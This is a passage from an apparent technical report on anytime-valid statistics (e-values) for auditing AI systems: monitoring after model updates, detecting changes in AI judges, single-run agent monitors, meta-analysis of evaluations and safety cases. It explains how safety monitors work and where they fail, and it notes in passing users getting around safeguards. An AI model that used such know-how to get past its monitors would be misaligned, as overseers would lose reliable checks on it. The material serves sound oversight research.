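*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) compared fixed-start and restarted monitors on models that predict which American mortgage borrowers will repay early. Xu's standard is a minimum "calibration slope", which measures how strongly early repayment follows the model's scores. From January 2016 to August 2025, the plain product never reached 20, either for a model retrained every January or for one frozen in 2015.

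A restarted rule did raise an alarm for the frozen model, in April 2018. It computes an anytime-valid interval for the slope from each start month, and raises an alarm when the intervals no longer all overlap. Both results can be right because the rule detects any change in the slope, whereas the product tests whether the slope is below the minimum of 0.646. The frozen model's slope over the whole period was about 0.76, so its scores could have become less informative and still met the standard.

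The restarted rule guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. This guarantee can be very conservative. In Xu's simulations with a constant slope, only 6–7% of runs raised a false alarm within 144 months.

### When the model is updated

In an earlier period of Xu's data, the rule raised an alarm for the retrained model in January 2005, the month it was first retrained after monitoring began. With language models, things other than the model can also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts and users, changes in the documents a system retrieves, and new kinds of adversarial use.

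Whether a change means the accumulated evidence must be reset depends on the claim. If the claim is about the service users receive, the null hypothesis covers whatever model, filters and instructions were running each month. The running product of e-values can then continue through updates, but a rejection may be due to a version that no longer exists. If the claim is about one version, the running product must be reset to 1 when that version is replaced. A change in users can also make a claim about live traffic false, even if the model stays the same. It would not affect a claim about a fixed pool of prompts, though the pool would be a poorer guide to real use.

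Suppose version 1 produced an e-value of 10.1 against the claim that it met the safety standard, and version 2 has so far produced 2.8. Their product, about 28, is large enough to reject the claim that both versions met the standard, but the e-value against version 2 alone is still 2.8.

Evidence about version 1 can count towards a claim about version 2 only with an extra assumption. Evidence of a fault carries over if version 2 is at least as harmful as version 1, because version 2 could then be safe only if version 1 was. Developers often release updates to fix faults, so this assumption is seldom reasonable. Evidence of safety carries over if version 2 is no more harmful than version 1, which is usually what the new audit is meant to establish.

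An auditor can test that link instead of assuming it. If version 2's rate is at least 2%, then either version 1's rate was at least 1.5% or the update added at least half a percentage point. An auditor with an e-value against each possibility can report the smaller one as evidence that version 2's rate is below 2%. This could save work if the two versions give identical answers to most prompts. If a test such as the one by Richter and colleagues found no difference, that would not be enough to rule out an increase of half a point, since the test may have lacked power.

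Even when the wealth resets to 1, an auditor can use results from version 1 to choose the bet on version 2, just as one auditor can use another's report to choose a bet.

If each audit supports a separate decision, each version can have its own 5% false-alarm limit. If the auditor wants a single 5% limit across all versions, the thresholds could be 40 for the first version, 80 for the second and 160 for the third. At a true rate of 5%, each doubling requires about 43 more prompts.

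*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses a similar division for models that change while in use. Its example is a hospital's question-answering model, updated weekly, under a contract that allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. The system releases only answers whose confidence score passes a threshold. For each possible threshold, an e-process measures the evidence that the threshold is safe to use. Khosravi and Huo argue that a test calibrated on the old scores doesn't carry over to an updated model, because the update changes both the scores and the failures. One version of their method divides time into epochs and requires every threshold to be approved again in each epoch, with a smaller share of the permitted error each time.

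In the paper's experiments, the proposed method was the only one of ten that stayed within its error bound and still released answers in every setting. The bound lets the error rate exceed 5% by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers, and it assumes that the model changes little within an epoch.

### Did the system change, or the judge?

A provider may also update an AI judge without telling anyone, which will change the scores of an unchanged system. *Who Drifted* addresses this with a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores some of them at regular intervals, and a second e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. A change in the monitored system can't affect these answers, so an alarm from this e-process points to the judge. If both e-processes raise alarms close together, the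 rule attributes both to the judge, because the judge's scores can no longer support a finding against the system.

In one experiment, the judge switched from one Gemini model to another, and the method correctly identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating a conventional test on recent scores, which is common practice, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

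The second e-process has to detect a change in the judge quickly. If the main monitor reacts to the change long before the labelled answers reveal it, the auditor will wrongly blame the system.

### Monitoring with few labels

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure counts plans, so it doesn't show how many tools were monitored. Dolin and colleagues argue that occasional checks by clinicians find problems too late. They want hospitals to test the null hypotheses that the data have not changed and that performance has not dropped by more than a set amount.

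Their argument covers predictive models, such as those used in diagnosis, but not language models. Most of the tests they list make a single comparison between two dates. A hospital that repeated such a test every month without correction would have the peeking problem again, which an e-process would avoid.

The second null is usually more useful. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do little harm. Their method uses anytime-valid bounds on the model's error rate and works even when labels arrive late and in batches.

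*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to cases where labels are scarce. Another model labels every case, and a small sample of true labels corrects for that model's average error. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the deployed model's average error since launch exceeds an upper bound on its original error plus a tolerance.

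They tested this on a small language model answering questions, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 when it used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. The default limit on false alarms in their experiments was 25%, much looser than the 5% used here, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

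Earlier good results also delay detection with this monitor, because its null concerns the average rate since launch. In the running example, the null becomes false only about 333 prompts after the rate jumps to 5%, and evidence against it can't start to build up until then. A short monitoring period reduces the delay but discards older data.

### Late labels and logs that are not random samples

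Late labels cause no problem if the delay is unrelated to the result, but often it is related. Suppose the auditor samples 200 answers, four of them harmful, so the rate is exactly 2%. Users complain about the harmful ones, and reviewers label all four within a week, along with half of the harmless ones. The rate among the first 102 labels is then 3.9%, and the usual bet gains about 3% per label on average, even though the null is true. The auditor can avoid this by waiting until the whole batch is labeled, or by using the labels strictly in the order the answers were drawn.

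A log of complaints or flagged conversations is not a random sample either, and weighting can't correct for this unless the auditor knows each answer's chance of selection. Those chances can be changed over time. In *Who Drifted*, the monitor sends more answers to an expensive judge as evidence of a fault grows. This is valid because the sampling rate depends only on past results.

Even when the log is complete, the bet's assumption can fail if the auditor reads the answers in order. The bet assumes that each new answer has at most a 2% chance of being harmful given everything before it. But a user who finds a way around the safeguards may repeat it for an hour, so one harmful answer makes the next more likely. The chance for the next answer can then exceed 2% even when the month's overall rate is below 2%.

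Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly this kind of assumption can fail. Their monitor watched forecasting models on real data such as traffic and electricity use, under the null hypothesis that the order of the forecast errors carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real data, with no errors added, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, when it should have done so in at most about seven. E-detectors did no better, even with the threshold at 100,000.

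The alarms were correct in a sense, because successive errors in real data are related, which made the null false. But they did not indicate whether the forecasts had deteriorated, and the automatic response to them sometimes made the forecasts much worse. Han and Qu recommend first running any such monitor on fault-free data and reporting how often it raises an alarm.

An auditor of a language model can avoid this dependence by waiting until the month is over and drawing answers at random, with replacement, from the full log. Each draw's chance of being harmful then equals the month's actual rate of harmful answers, however closely related the conversations were. But the auditor can't raise an alarm until the month has ended.

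### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Some monitors watch a single task instead of a month of traffic. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that an AI agent's current run will end in a correct answer. After each step, another model scores the run so far. The method estimates how much more likely those scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm if this ratio gets high enough.

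Raising an alarm at 1/α would be valid if the exact ratio were known. The method has to estimate the ratio from past runs, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of successful runs. With a 5% limit and their default settings, that set must contain at least 116 runs before the monitor can raise any alarm.

The method was tested on six datasets with three agents. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

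| Method | False-alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Stopping bad runs early also saved computation. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent used 84% of the original tokens (the units of text a model processes), but its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

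*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results for E-valuator. It compared E-valuator with a simple rule that raises an alarm when a safety score first drops below a calibrated level, using mathematics problems and two sets of harmful conversations. The simple rule caught about as many failures overall and caught them earlier, after roughly half of the answer in the mathematics tests. Each method did better on one of the two sets of conversations. The version of E-valuator with its alarm at 1/α exceeded permitted false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% with one of the models.

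The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers with a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose one. There seems to be little reason to prefer the e-value method for short tasks with plenty of labelled examples.

Multiplying E-valuator's results across runs would not help an auditor much either, because the product would test the claim that *every* run will succeed, which is known to be false for most agents. To monitor the failure rate over months, the auditor should sample finished runs and bet on that rate directly. Both kinds of single-run monitor also need new calibration data after an update, because their thresholds come from runs of the old version.

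## Do e-values suit meta-analysis of third-party evaluations?

A meta-analysis combines several studies of one question into a single test or estimate. AI auditors don't seem to have done this with e-values yet, but during the COVID-19 pandemic, medical research teams in several countries pooled e-values from clinical trials that were still running. This is the closest precedent for pooling third-party AI evaluations.

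### When results decide which studies exist

A conventional meta-analysis takes the set of studies as given, so its p-values and intervals are correct only if neither the number of studies nor the date of the analysis depends on the results. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) uses the term accumulation bias for the error that arises when earlier results influence either one.

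AI evaluators already use earlier results to decide what to study. In an international joint exercise, AI agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when the user's request was harmless. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea then investigated this in a joint evaluation of data leakage (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). That is a sensible use of research time, but a later meta-analysis would include their study only because of the first exercise's results.

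Ter Schure and Grünwald simulated an extreme version in which the null hypothesis is always true. Another study always follows a significant positive result, never follows a significant negative one, and follows an inconclusive one 10% of the time after the first study and 2% of the time after later ones. The table shows how often a conventional meta-analysis at the 5% level raises a false alarm under these rules. The last column follows from the continuation rates.

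| Studies in the series | False-alarm rate | Share of series that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 53% | 0.001% |

Subtracting the average bias from the estimate would not fix the test, because selection also changes the shape of the distribution. With three studies, the false-alarm rate is 23%, but the bias alone would give only 18%. Calculating the bias would also require the continuation rates, which nobody knows in practice.

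Multiplying e-values avoids the problem because a study that nobody runs counts as 1. Ville's inequality then ensures that at most 5% of all the series that start will ever produce a false alarm. It doesn't limit the rate among long series alone, so the 5% limit may not hold in a review of only the most heavily studied questions. In this simulation, only about one series in 100,000 reaches a fifth study, and it gets there through a run of misleading results, so a pooled e-value would often be misleading too.

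The bias can also go the other way. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of a treatment that works. If both find the effect, researchers may not run a third trial or a meta-analysis, but if one misses it, they run more trials to resolve the disagreement, and the meta-analysis then includes the misleading result.

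### How ALL-IN meta-analysis works

Ter Schure and Grünwald (2022), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (short for "Anytime Live and Leading INterim"), propose multiplying e-values across trials as the evidence comes in. A trial contributes its final e-value if it has finished and its current e-value if it hasn't. A trial that has recorded no infections yet contributes 1. Researchers may use the running product to decide which trials to start, extend or stop.

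In their first example, the null hypothesis is that a COVID-19 vaccine prevents at most 30% of infections, and the bet is that it prevents 50%. If the two groups are of equal size, each infection in the placebo group multiplies wealth by about 1.13, and each infection in the vaccine group multiplies it by about 0.81. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had 162 infections in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, which turns $1 into about $118 million. CureVac's trial had 145 and 83, which turns $1 into only $1.84.

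CureVac's planned analysis was conventional and had used up its permitted false-alarm rate. If the company had used e-values from the start, a new trial could have continued from the e-value of 1.84, though that is weak evidence.

The method also gives an anytime-valid interval. In its simplest form, the interval is the standard weighted average of the trials' estimates, plus or minus a larger margin than usual.

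To plan a new study, ter Schure and Grünwald suggest calculating how much it would typically multiply the existing evidence. They take the expected logarithm of the study's e-value under an assumed effect and exponentiate it. In the running example, this anticipated growth is about 26 for an audit of 200 prompts at a true rate of 5%. If the first auditor has already reached an e-value of 10.1, the second needs to multiply it by only about 2 to reach 20, which would take very roughly 40 prompts. This seems a better basis for planning a small follow-up audit than asking whether the audit could settle the question alone.

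### The BCG vaccine collaboration

BCG is an old vaccine against tuberculosis. In early 2020, there was some evidence that it also protected against other respiratory infections, and researchers started more than 20 trials of it against COVID-19. Many of these trials planned to check their results early. If researchers had drawn conclusions from each trial separately, the chance of wrongly finding a benefit in at least one could have been far above 5%.

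The ALL-IN-META-BCG-CORONA collaboration pooled trials of the BCG vaccine in healthcare workers. On 29 May 2020, before any results were available, its steering committee set the null hypothesis that BCG has no effect in any trial. The smallest effect of interest was a 20% reduction in infections, or a hazard ratio of 0.8 (the infection rate in the vaccinated group divided by the rate in the other group). The committee required a pooled e-value of 400 for infections and 44 for hospital admissions. The trials were meant to count infections the same way. The first definition required a positive PCR test, but in April 2021 the collaboration widened it to include rapid antigen tests and lung scans.

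Reviewers from Cochrane Netherlands, part of a network that produces medical reviews, checked the trials for possible bias using the protocols rather than the results, so the findings could not influence which trials qualified. The committee also kept trials in older people in a separate meta-analysis, because BCG might help one group and harm the other.

Each trial uploaded a file with one row per participant, and the statisticians checked the dates and asked the trial teams to correct errors. A dashboard showed the pooled e-value. At first, each trial's data manager could see only that number and their own trial's contribution. The collaboration launched the dashboard once three trials were ready, because with only two, either team could have divided the pooled e-value by its own to learn the other's result.

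The steering committee was meant to stay blinded to interim results until every trial had ended. But Ter Schure and Grünwald later wrote that the committee saw results after the first trials were complete, when the meta-analysis was close to finishing.

The table shows the results for infections.

| Trial | Participants planned | Participants included | Infections | e-value for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
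| Netherlands | 1,500 | 1,496 | 206 | 1.88 |
| South Africa | 440 | 1,000 | 172 | 0.10 |
| United States | 1,800 | 575 | 31 | 0.47 |
| Denmark | 1,500 | 1,221 | 63 | 0.27 |
| Hungary | 950 | 10 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Brazil | 400 | 131 | 20 | 1.05 |
| Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique (secondary analysis only) | 1,050 | 364 | 80 | 1.98 |

The primary analysis covered the first six trials, with 4,433 participants. Their e-values multiply to about 0.02, far below 400. There were 251 infections among people who received BCG and 244 among those who didn't. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with an anytime-valid 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.35. BCG therefore had little or no effect on infections, although the interval did not quite rule out a 20% reduction. Hospital admissions were too rare to support a conclusion, with 13 in the BCG group and 7 in the other.

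The Hungarian trial recruited only ten people. Under a conventional plan, it would have failed, but here it contributed whatever evidence it had, without any change to the analysis.

According to ter Schure and colleagues, the pooled data could rule out a clinically relevant benefit by the end of 2020, before any trial had finished. Most of the evidence came from interim results in South Africa and the Netherlands. Nobody drew that conclusion at the time. The collaboration had not planned a rule for stopping when a benefit looked unlikely. Ter Schure and Grünwald chose the 30% margin used to reach the early conclusion in hindsight. The trials also shared their data too late to influence decisions, and one spent two and a half years preparing a data-transfer agreement.

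The collaboration therefore showed that independent teams can agree on a bet and pool their e-values, but not that doing so saves time. AI auditors may find it easier to share data, since counts of harmful answers contain no medical records, but they may be just as unwilling to reveal their prompts.

### What the flexibility costs

For the seven BCG trials, the anytime-valid interval extends 3.04 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a conventional 95% interval. The estimated hazard ratio is 0.98, with a standard error of 0.084 on the log scale, so the anytime-valid interval runs from 0.76 to 1.27. A conventional interval from the same data would run from about 0.83 to 1.16 and would exclude the 20% reduction that the collaboration cared about, but it would be valid only if the set of trials and the date of the analysis did not depend on the results.

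At these widths, an anytime-valid interval needs roughly 2.4 times as much data to be as narrow as a conventional one. The increase is smaller for a test that can stop early. The collaboration calculated that, at its strict threshold and with 80% power, a conventional test for a 20% reduction would need 1,069 infections. The e-value test could need up to 1,345, but would need 874 on average.

This flexibility is not always useful. Ter Schure and colleagues give the example of tecovirimat, a drug for mpox. Five trials started under a common World Health Organization protocol, each independently of the others' results. The outbreak then subsided, and further trials became unlikely. Because the set of trials was closed and earlier results had not influenced it, conventional intervals are valid and anytime-valid ones would be wider than necessary.

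Organisers who can control the studies can also use group-sequential methods, which divide the permitted false-alarm rate among several looks at the data, usually with very strict early thresholds. The organisers need a maximum sample size to work out how much of that rate to use at each look, and they have to stop once they reach that size.

Bayesian meta-analysis combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed beforehand. An analyst who really holds those beliefs can update them at any time, whatever prompted the next study. But the priors commonly chosen for convenience do not guarantee a limit on false alarms. Trial teams often try to control false alarms by simulating their planned design to choose thresholds, but if the studies depart from that design, the false-alarm rate is unknown.

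| Method | What organisers need to control | If studies continue beyond the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Number of studies and date of analysis | Guarantee lost |
| Group-sequential | Maximum sample size | Guarantee lost |
| Bayesian, with simulated thresholds | Design used in the simulation | False-alarm rate unknown |
| ALL-IN | Bets fixed before the data, all results reported | Guarantee holds |

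In the journal's published reviews of ter Schure and Grünwald's paper, one reviewer approved the first version outright and two had reservations. Ewelina Rogozinska, who works on evidence synthesis, doubted that the method was as simple as they said and found the betting language hard to follow. She pointed out that they had tried it only in a pandemic, when data sharing was unusually good. Ter Schure and Grünwald replied that they had no empirical evidence that people find it simple, but that the rival methods, with their stopping rules and maximum sample sizes, are harder. They added a worked example showing that published summary figures give nearly the same e-values as the participants' records.

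Rogozinska's point about the setting remains valid. The mathematics is sound, but a single collaboration whose interim results nobody used is weak evidence that the method works well in practice.

### What joint tests of AI systems have found

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the obvious place to look for pooled AI evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members, including the European Union and the United States. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an earlier joint exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

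The network's third exercise, on AI agents, is more useful here because it looked at how much the results depend on how people run the test. The UK, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia gave two models sets of hacking puzzles, then changed one setting at a time. In the other half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, people checked the verdicts of two AI judges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reported the following.

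| What differed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | The largest effect on success |
| Instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Randomness setting ("temperature") | Higher settings lowered one model's success but not the other's |
| AI judge or human scorer | They disagreed on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language |

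These findings suggest that laboratories should worry more about agreeing on tasks and scoring than about the exact wording of the agent's instructions. But the exercise tested only two models on the puzzles, and a non-significant effect may still be real. The result for tools may also be less general than it looks, since the two main tools, Bash and Python, can do many of the same things.

Chance also made a large difference. When two models attempted each of 79 puzzles ten times, they solved the puzzle on some attempts and failed on others for 49% and 57% of the set, respectively. Two laboratories that each ran the test once would therefore disagree about many puzzles, even with identical settings. An e-value can allow for this variation, but it cannot correct for laboratories defining failure differently.

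In the fraud and leakage tests, an agent could fail a harmless task by leaking data, but also by refusing the task or being unable to use a tool. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. A laboratory that counts only harmful actions would report a much lower failure rate and test a different null hypothesis. Some human scorers always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a task as impossible to assess.

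The exercise did not measure how much results would vary between independent laboratories, because Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests and the three teams on the hacking puzzles started from the same set-up. Pass rates for the larger model ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages, but different people translated the tasks and scored the answers in each language, so the range reflects differences in translation and scoring as well as in the model's behaviour.

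Common definitions, which would help any kind of meta-analysis, may be on the way. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations from a network meeting in December 2025, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July.

Still, e-values seem a poor choice for the main analysis of a joint exercise like this one. The organisers fixed the participants and the number of tasks in advance, much as in the mpox trials. For the hacking puzzles, they used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which suits a question about what makes results vary because it estimates the effects of tasks, models and settings together. E-values are more useful when an exercise's findings lead other laboratories to test the same claim.

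### When the true rates differ between laboratories

Junfeng Wang, another reviewer of the ALL-IN paper, wanted a direct answer to the problem of trials with different true effects. Ter Schure and Grünwald replied that such differences do not invalidate the test, because its null hypothesis is that no trial has an effect. The false-alarm rate does not depend on whether the effects would be similar if the null were false.

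However, differences between laboratories can greatly reduce power. Suppose the rate of harmful answers is 5% at laboratory A and 1% at laboratory B, perhaps because B tests the model with an extra safety filter. The claim that the rate is at most 2% at both laboratories is then false. If each laboratory runs 400 prompts and bets on 5%, A's e-value will typically be about 670 and B's about 0.0002. Their product is only about 0.12, while their average is about 335.

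Multiplying e-values makes sense if analysts expect either all the laboratories to have a similar fault or none to have one. If a fault might appear at only some of them, averaging is safer. The BCG collaboration dealt with this by including only trials in which it expected any benefit to be in the same direction. Ter Schure and Grünwald also recommend averaging for trials that researchers don't know how to group.

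Neither rule tests the *average* rate. Suppose four laboratories have a true rate of 1% and a fifth has 5%, for an average of 1.8%. With enough prompts, the average of the five e-values will pass 20 because the fifth e-value keeps growing and the others cannot fall below zero. This correctly rejects the hypothesis that every laboratory's rate is at most 2%, even though the average rate is below 2%.

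To test the average across these five laboratories, the auditors could work in rounds, with each laboratory scoring one fresh answer per round. If m is the share of harmful answers in the round, they multiply wealth by

1 + λ × (m − 0.02),

where λ is between 0 and 50 and they fix it before the round. If the average rate is at most 2%, this bet makes no profit on average, however much the laboratories differ. It gives each laboratory equal weight.

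A claim about what *other* laboratories would find is harder to support. A random-effects model treats each laboratory's true rate as a draw from a wider distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread. For this purpose, five laboratories are five data points, however many prompts each one runs. Ter Schure and Grünwald describe anytime-valid intervals for such models as a major goal for future work. The interval for the BCG trials concerns a weighted average of the effects in those trials, and they concede that its meaning is unclear if the effects differ greatly.

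They also argue that an average effect of zero is an odd null hypothesis, because the treatment could still help in some trials and harm in others. This objection is weaker for AI evaluations, where "at most 2% harmful answers across typical set-ups" is a reasonable claim to test. But if people worry that a model might fail badly somewhere, a test of every laboratory's claim is more useful than a test of the average.

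### Results that nobody reports

E-values remain valid when some studies are never run, but not when studies are run and their results hidden. Ter Schure and Grünwald call the first problem accumulation bias and the second publication bias. If a second study takes place, its data are an unbiased sample whatever prompted it, but data from a published study may be biased because the decision to publish can depend on the results.

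Suppose 20 auditors each test a sound model on 200 fresh prompts. The model's true harmful-answer rate is exactly 2%, and each auditor bets that it is 5%. Each e-value then has an expected value of 1. If only the largest e-value is published, its expected value is about 14, and it has about a 14% chance of being at least 20, compared with 0.7% for a single auditor's e-value. If the auditors instead made all-or-nothing bets, each giving an e-value of 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, that chance would be 64%.

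The effect of selective publication depends on which results are withheld. A campaigner looking for faults might publish only large e-values against the claim that the model is safe, which produces false alarms. A developer might suppress those same results, which does not raise the false-alarm rate of the test for faults but can hide a real fault. A developer that commissions 20 audits and publishes only the strongest evidence against the claim that the model is *unsafe* can make an unsafe model look safe.

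A complete register of audits would repair part of the damage. If a reader knows that 20 auditors started, the largest e-value divided by 20 is still valid, because it can't exceed the average of all 20. More generally, the reader can add up the published e-values and divide by the number of registered audits, which counts every missing result as zero. If only the three results from the running example (10.1, 2.8 and 2.0) appeared out of 20, this would give about 0.75. The same approach fails for multiplication, because counting even one missing result as zero makes the whole product zero, and counting it as 1 assumes that nobody hid it because of what it showed.

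Dividing by 20 requires fixing the number of audits in advance. If more auditors may join later, the register could assign each auditor a smaller weight than the last at sign-up, as a monitor can spread its stake over start dates (1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and so on). Later auditors would then need much larger e-values to affect the result.

The BCG collaboration published its analysis plan in June 2020 and entered the project in a public register of reviews in February 2021. Pooling the trials also brought out the result of the Hungarian trial, which might otherwise have gone unreported because the trial was too small to merit its own publication. But only six of the 20 eligible protocols contributed to the primary analysis. Most of the known delays were legal or came from funders, which is less worrying than delays caused by disappointing results. Even so, the false-alarm guarantee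 depends on no trial being missing because its results were disappointing.

A useful register entry for an AI audit would name the model version, the null hypothesis, the pool of prompts, the scoring rules and the first bet. The auditor would also promise to publish the counts even if they abandon the audit, and to report every answer they mark as impossible to assess. Otherwise they could discard inconvenient answers one at a time by marking them that way.

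AI tests are cheap enough that an auditor could finish one, look at the result and only then register it. A registry could prevent this by waiting until the auditor has registered the test before issuing the random seed that selects the prompts. The auditor could still use private practice runs to choose a better bet, but this would do no harm because the e-value would come entirely from prompts drawn after registration.

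## Can e-values accumulate support for a safety case?

A meta-analysis pools studies of one claim, but a decision to release an AI system rests on many claims. Developers increasingly set these out in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the format in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made safety cases part of their safety policies.

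### Where an e-value fits

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three building blocks. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is something like a set of test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the running example, the top claim might be that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of harmful answers. It could rest on five smaller claims:

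- The model gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the prompts in the pool.
- The graders recognise harmful answers.
- The pool resembles what users will ask.
- The model behaves in use as it does in tests.
- A rate below 2% is acceptable.

An e-value can support the first claim directly. The null hypothesis is that the claim is false, so the auditor bets against "the rate is at least 2%". E-values can help with the second and fourth claims if someone collects the right data. The fifth is a value judgement, which no test can settle.

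Patra and Jha (2026) propose in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that a result supports a claim only if the claim, the way the data were collected and the method's guarantee all match. An e-value from random draws matches a claim about the pool, but it matches a claim about users only if the third claim also holds.

E-values suit safety cases partly because safety cases have to be revised. Lee and colleagues point out that people discover an AI model's abilities only after training it, and that a provider may update the model without warning the company that built a product on it. They propose software to help developers revise a case after each round of testing, a tool for regulators or accredited outsiders to check it, and a registry of approved versions. Recalculating an ordinary p-value at every revision is a form of peeking, which raises the false alarm rate. In Patra and Jha's simulation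 of a study with 100 looks at the data, repeated p-values gave false alarms 37.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for an e-value method.

Feakins and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection: a safety case should follow a system from early design to retirement, but frontier AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are one check among many. E-values don't answer this objection because they only make the test results more rigorous.

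### How many clean prompts does a claim need?

A prompt is clean if the model's answer to it is harmless. With the earlier bet on 0.5%, 198 clean prompts in a row bring the auditor's wealth to 20, and it takes about 91 more clean prompts to offset each failure.

Auditors can share this work. If three auditors each have 66 clean prompts, each has an e-value of about 2.7, which is weak evidence alone, but the product of the three is about 20. Pooling lets three small audits count as one large one, even if nobody planned them together, though it doesn't reduce the total number of prompts needed.

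| Claim to support | Bet | Clean prompts to reach 20 | Further clean prompts per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 0.5% | 198 | 91 |
| Below 2% | Zero failures | 149 | Cannot recover |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 39,940 | 18,480 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | Zero failures | 29,960 | Cannot recover |

A bet on zero failures is the quickest if all goes well, but a single failure wipes out the whole pool's product for good.

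These figures are best cases because they assume the model never fails. A model whose true failure rate is 0.5% will sometimes fail, so the auditor typically needs about 370 prompts. At a true rate of 1%, the auditor needs about 2,550, and above roughly 1.1%, the auditor's wealth typically shrinks as prompts accumulate, even if the model meets the standard. An auditor who expects a rate near 1% should bet on 1%. That bet takes 296 prompts instead of 198 if the model never fails, but only about 960 instead of 2,550 if the true rate is 1%.

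For rare harms, the minimum number of clean prompts is about three (the natural logarithm of 20) divided by the permitted rate, and no choice of bet can lower this minimum. A permitted rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,960 clean prompts, and even a model that fails at a tenth of that rate has a 26% chance of failing at least once in that many prompts.

Engineers met the same obstacle with self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites a RAND calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. The e-value from a bet on zero deaths reaches 20 after the same distance.

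### Multiplying across different claims

Suppose a safety case claims that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of prompts on each of three topics (weapons, self-harm and fraud). An auditor gets 395 answers on weapons, none of them harmful, which gives an e-value of about 400. The auditor never tests the other two topics, so their e-values are 1. The product of the three e-values is about 400 and the average is about 134, so both are large even though two of the three topics were never tested.

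Both numbers are valid e-values, but against the wrong null hypothesis. They reject the global null, which here is that the model fails the standard on *all three* topics, so the auditor has shown only that the model meets the standard on at least one. The safety case needs the model to meet the standard on every topic, and there is no evidence for two of them.

An auditor looking for faults can pool evidence across topics, because a fault on any one topic is enough to discredit the system. Pooling is a problem when the aim is to support a safety case, because the case is only as good as its worst-supported claim.

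To establish every claim, each e-value must reach the threshold on its own. As with joint passes, the smallest of the three e-values is a valid e-value against "at least one claim is false", which is 1 here. The threshold can stay at 20 however many claims there are. If one claim is false, its e-value has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so the whole case has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, power falls as claims are added. If seven true claims each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all seven pass only 21% of the time.

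A reader who wants to rely on individual claims, even if the full case fails, needs a stricter rule. With seven claims and a threshold of 20 for each, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one could be as high as 35%. Raising each threshold to 140 lowers that maximum to 5%.

Auditors may still multiply e-values within a claim, even if their limits differ. As with different pass marks, an e-value against "at least 1%" also counts against "at least 2%", but not the other way round.

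### What does an e-value of 20 mean to a decision-maker?

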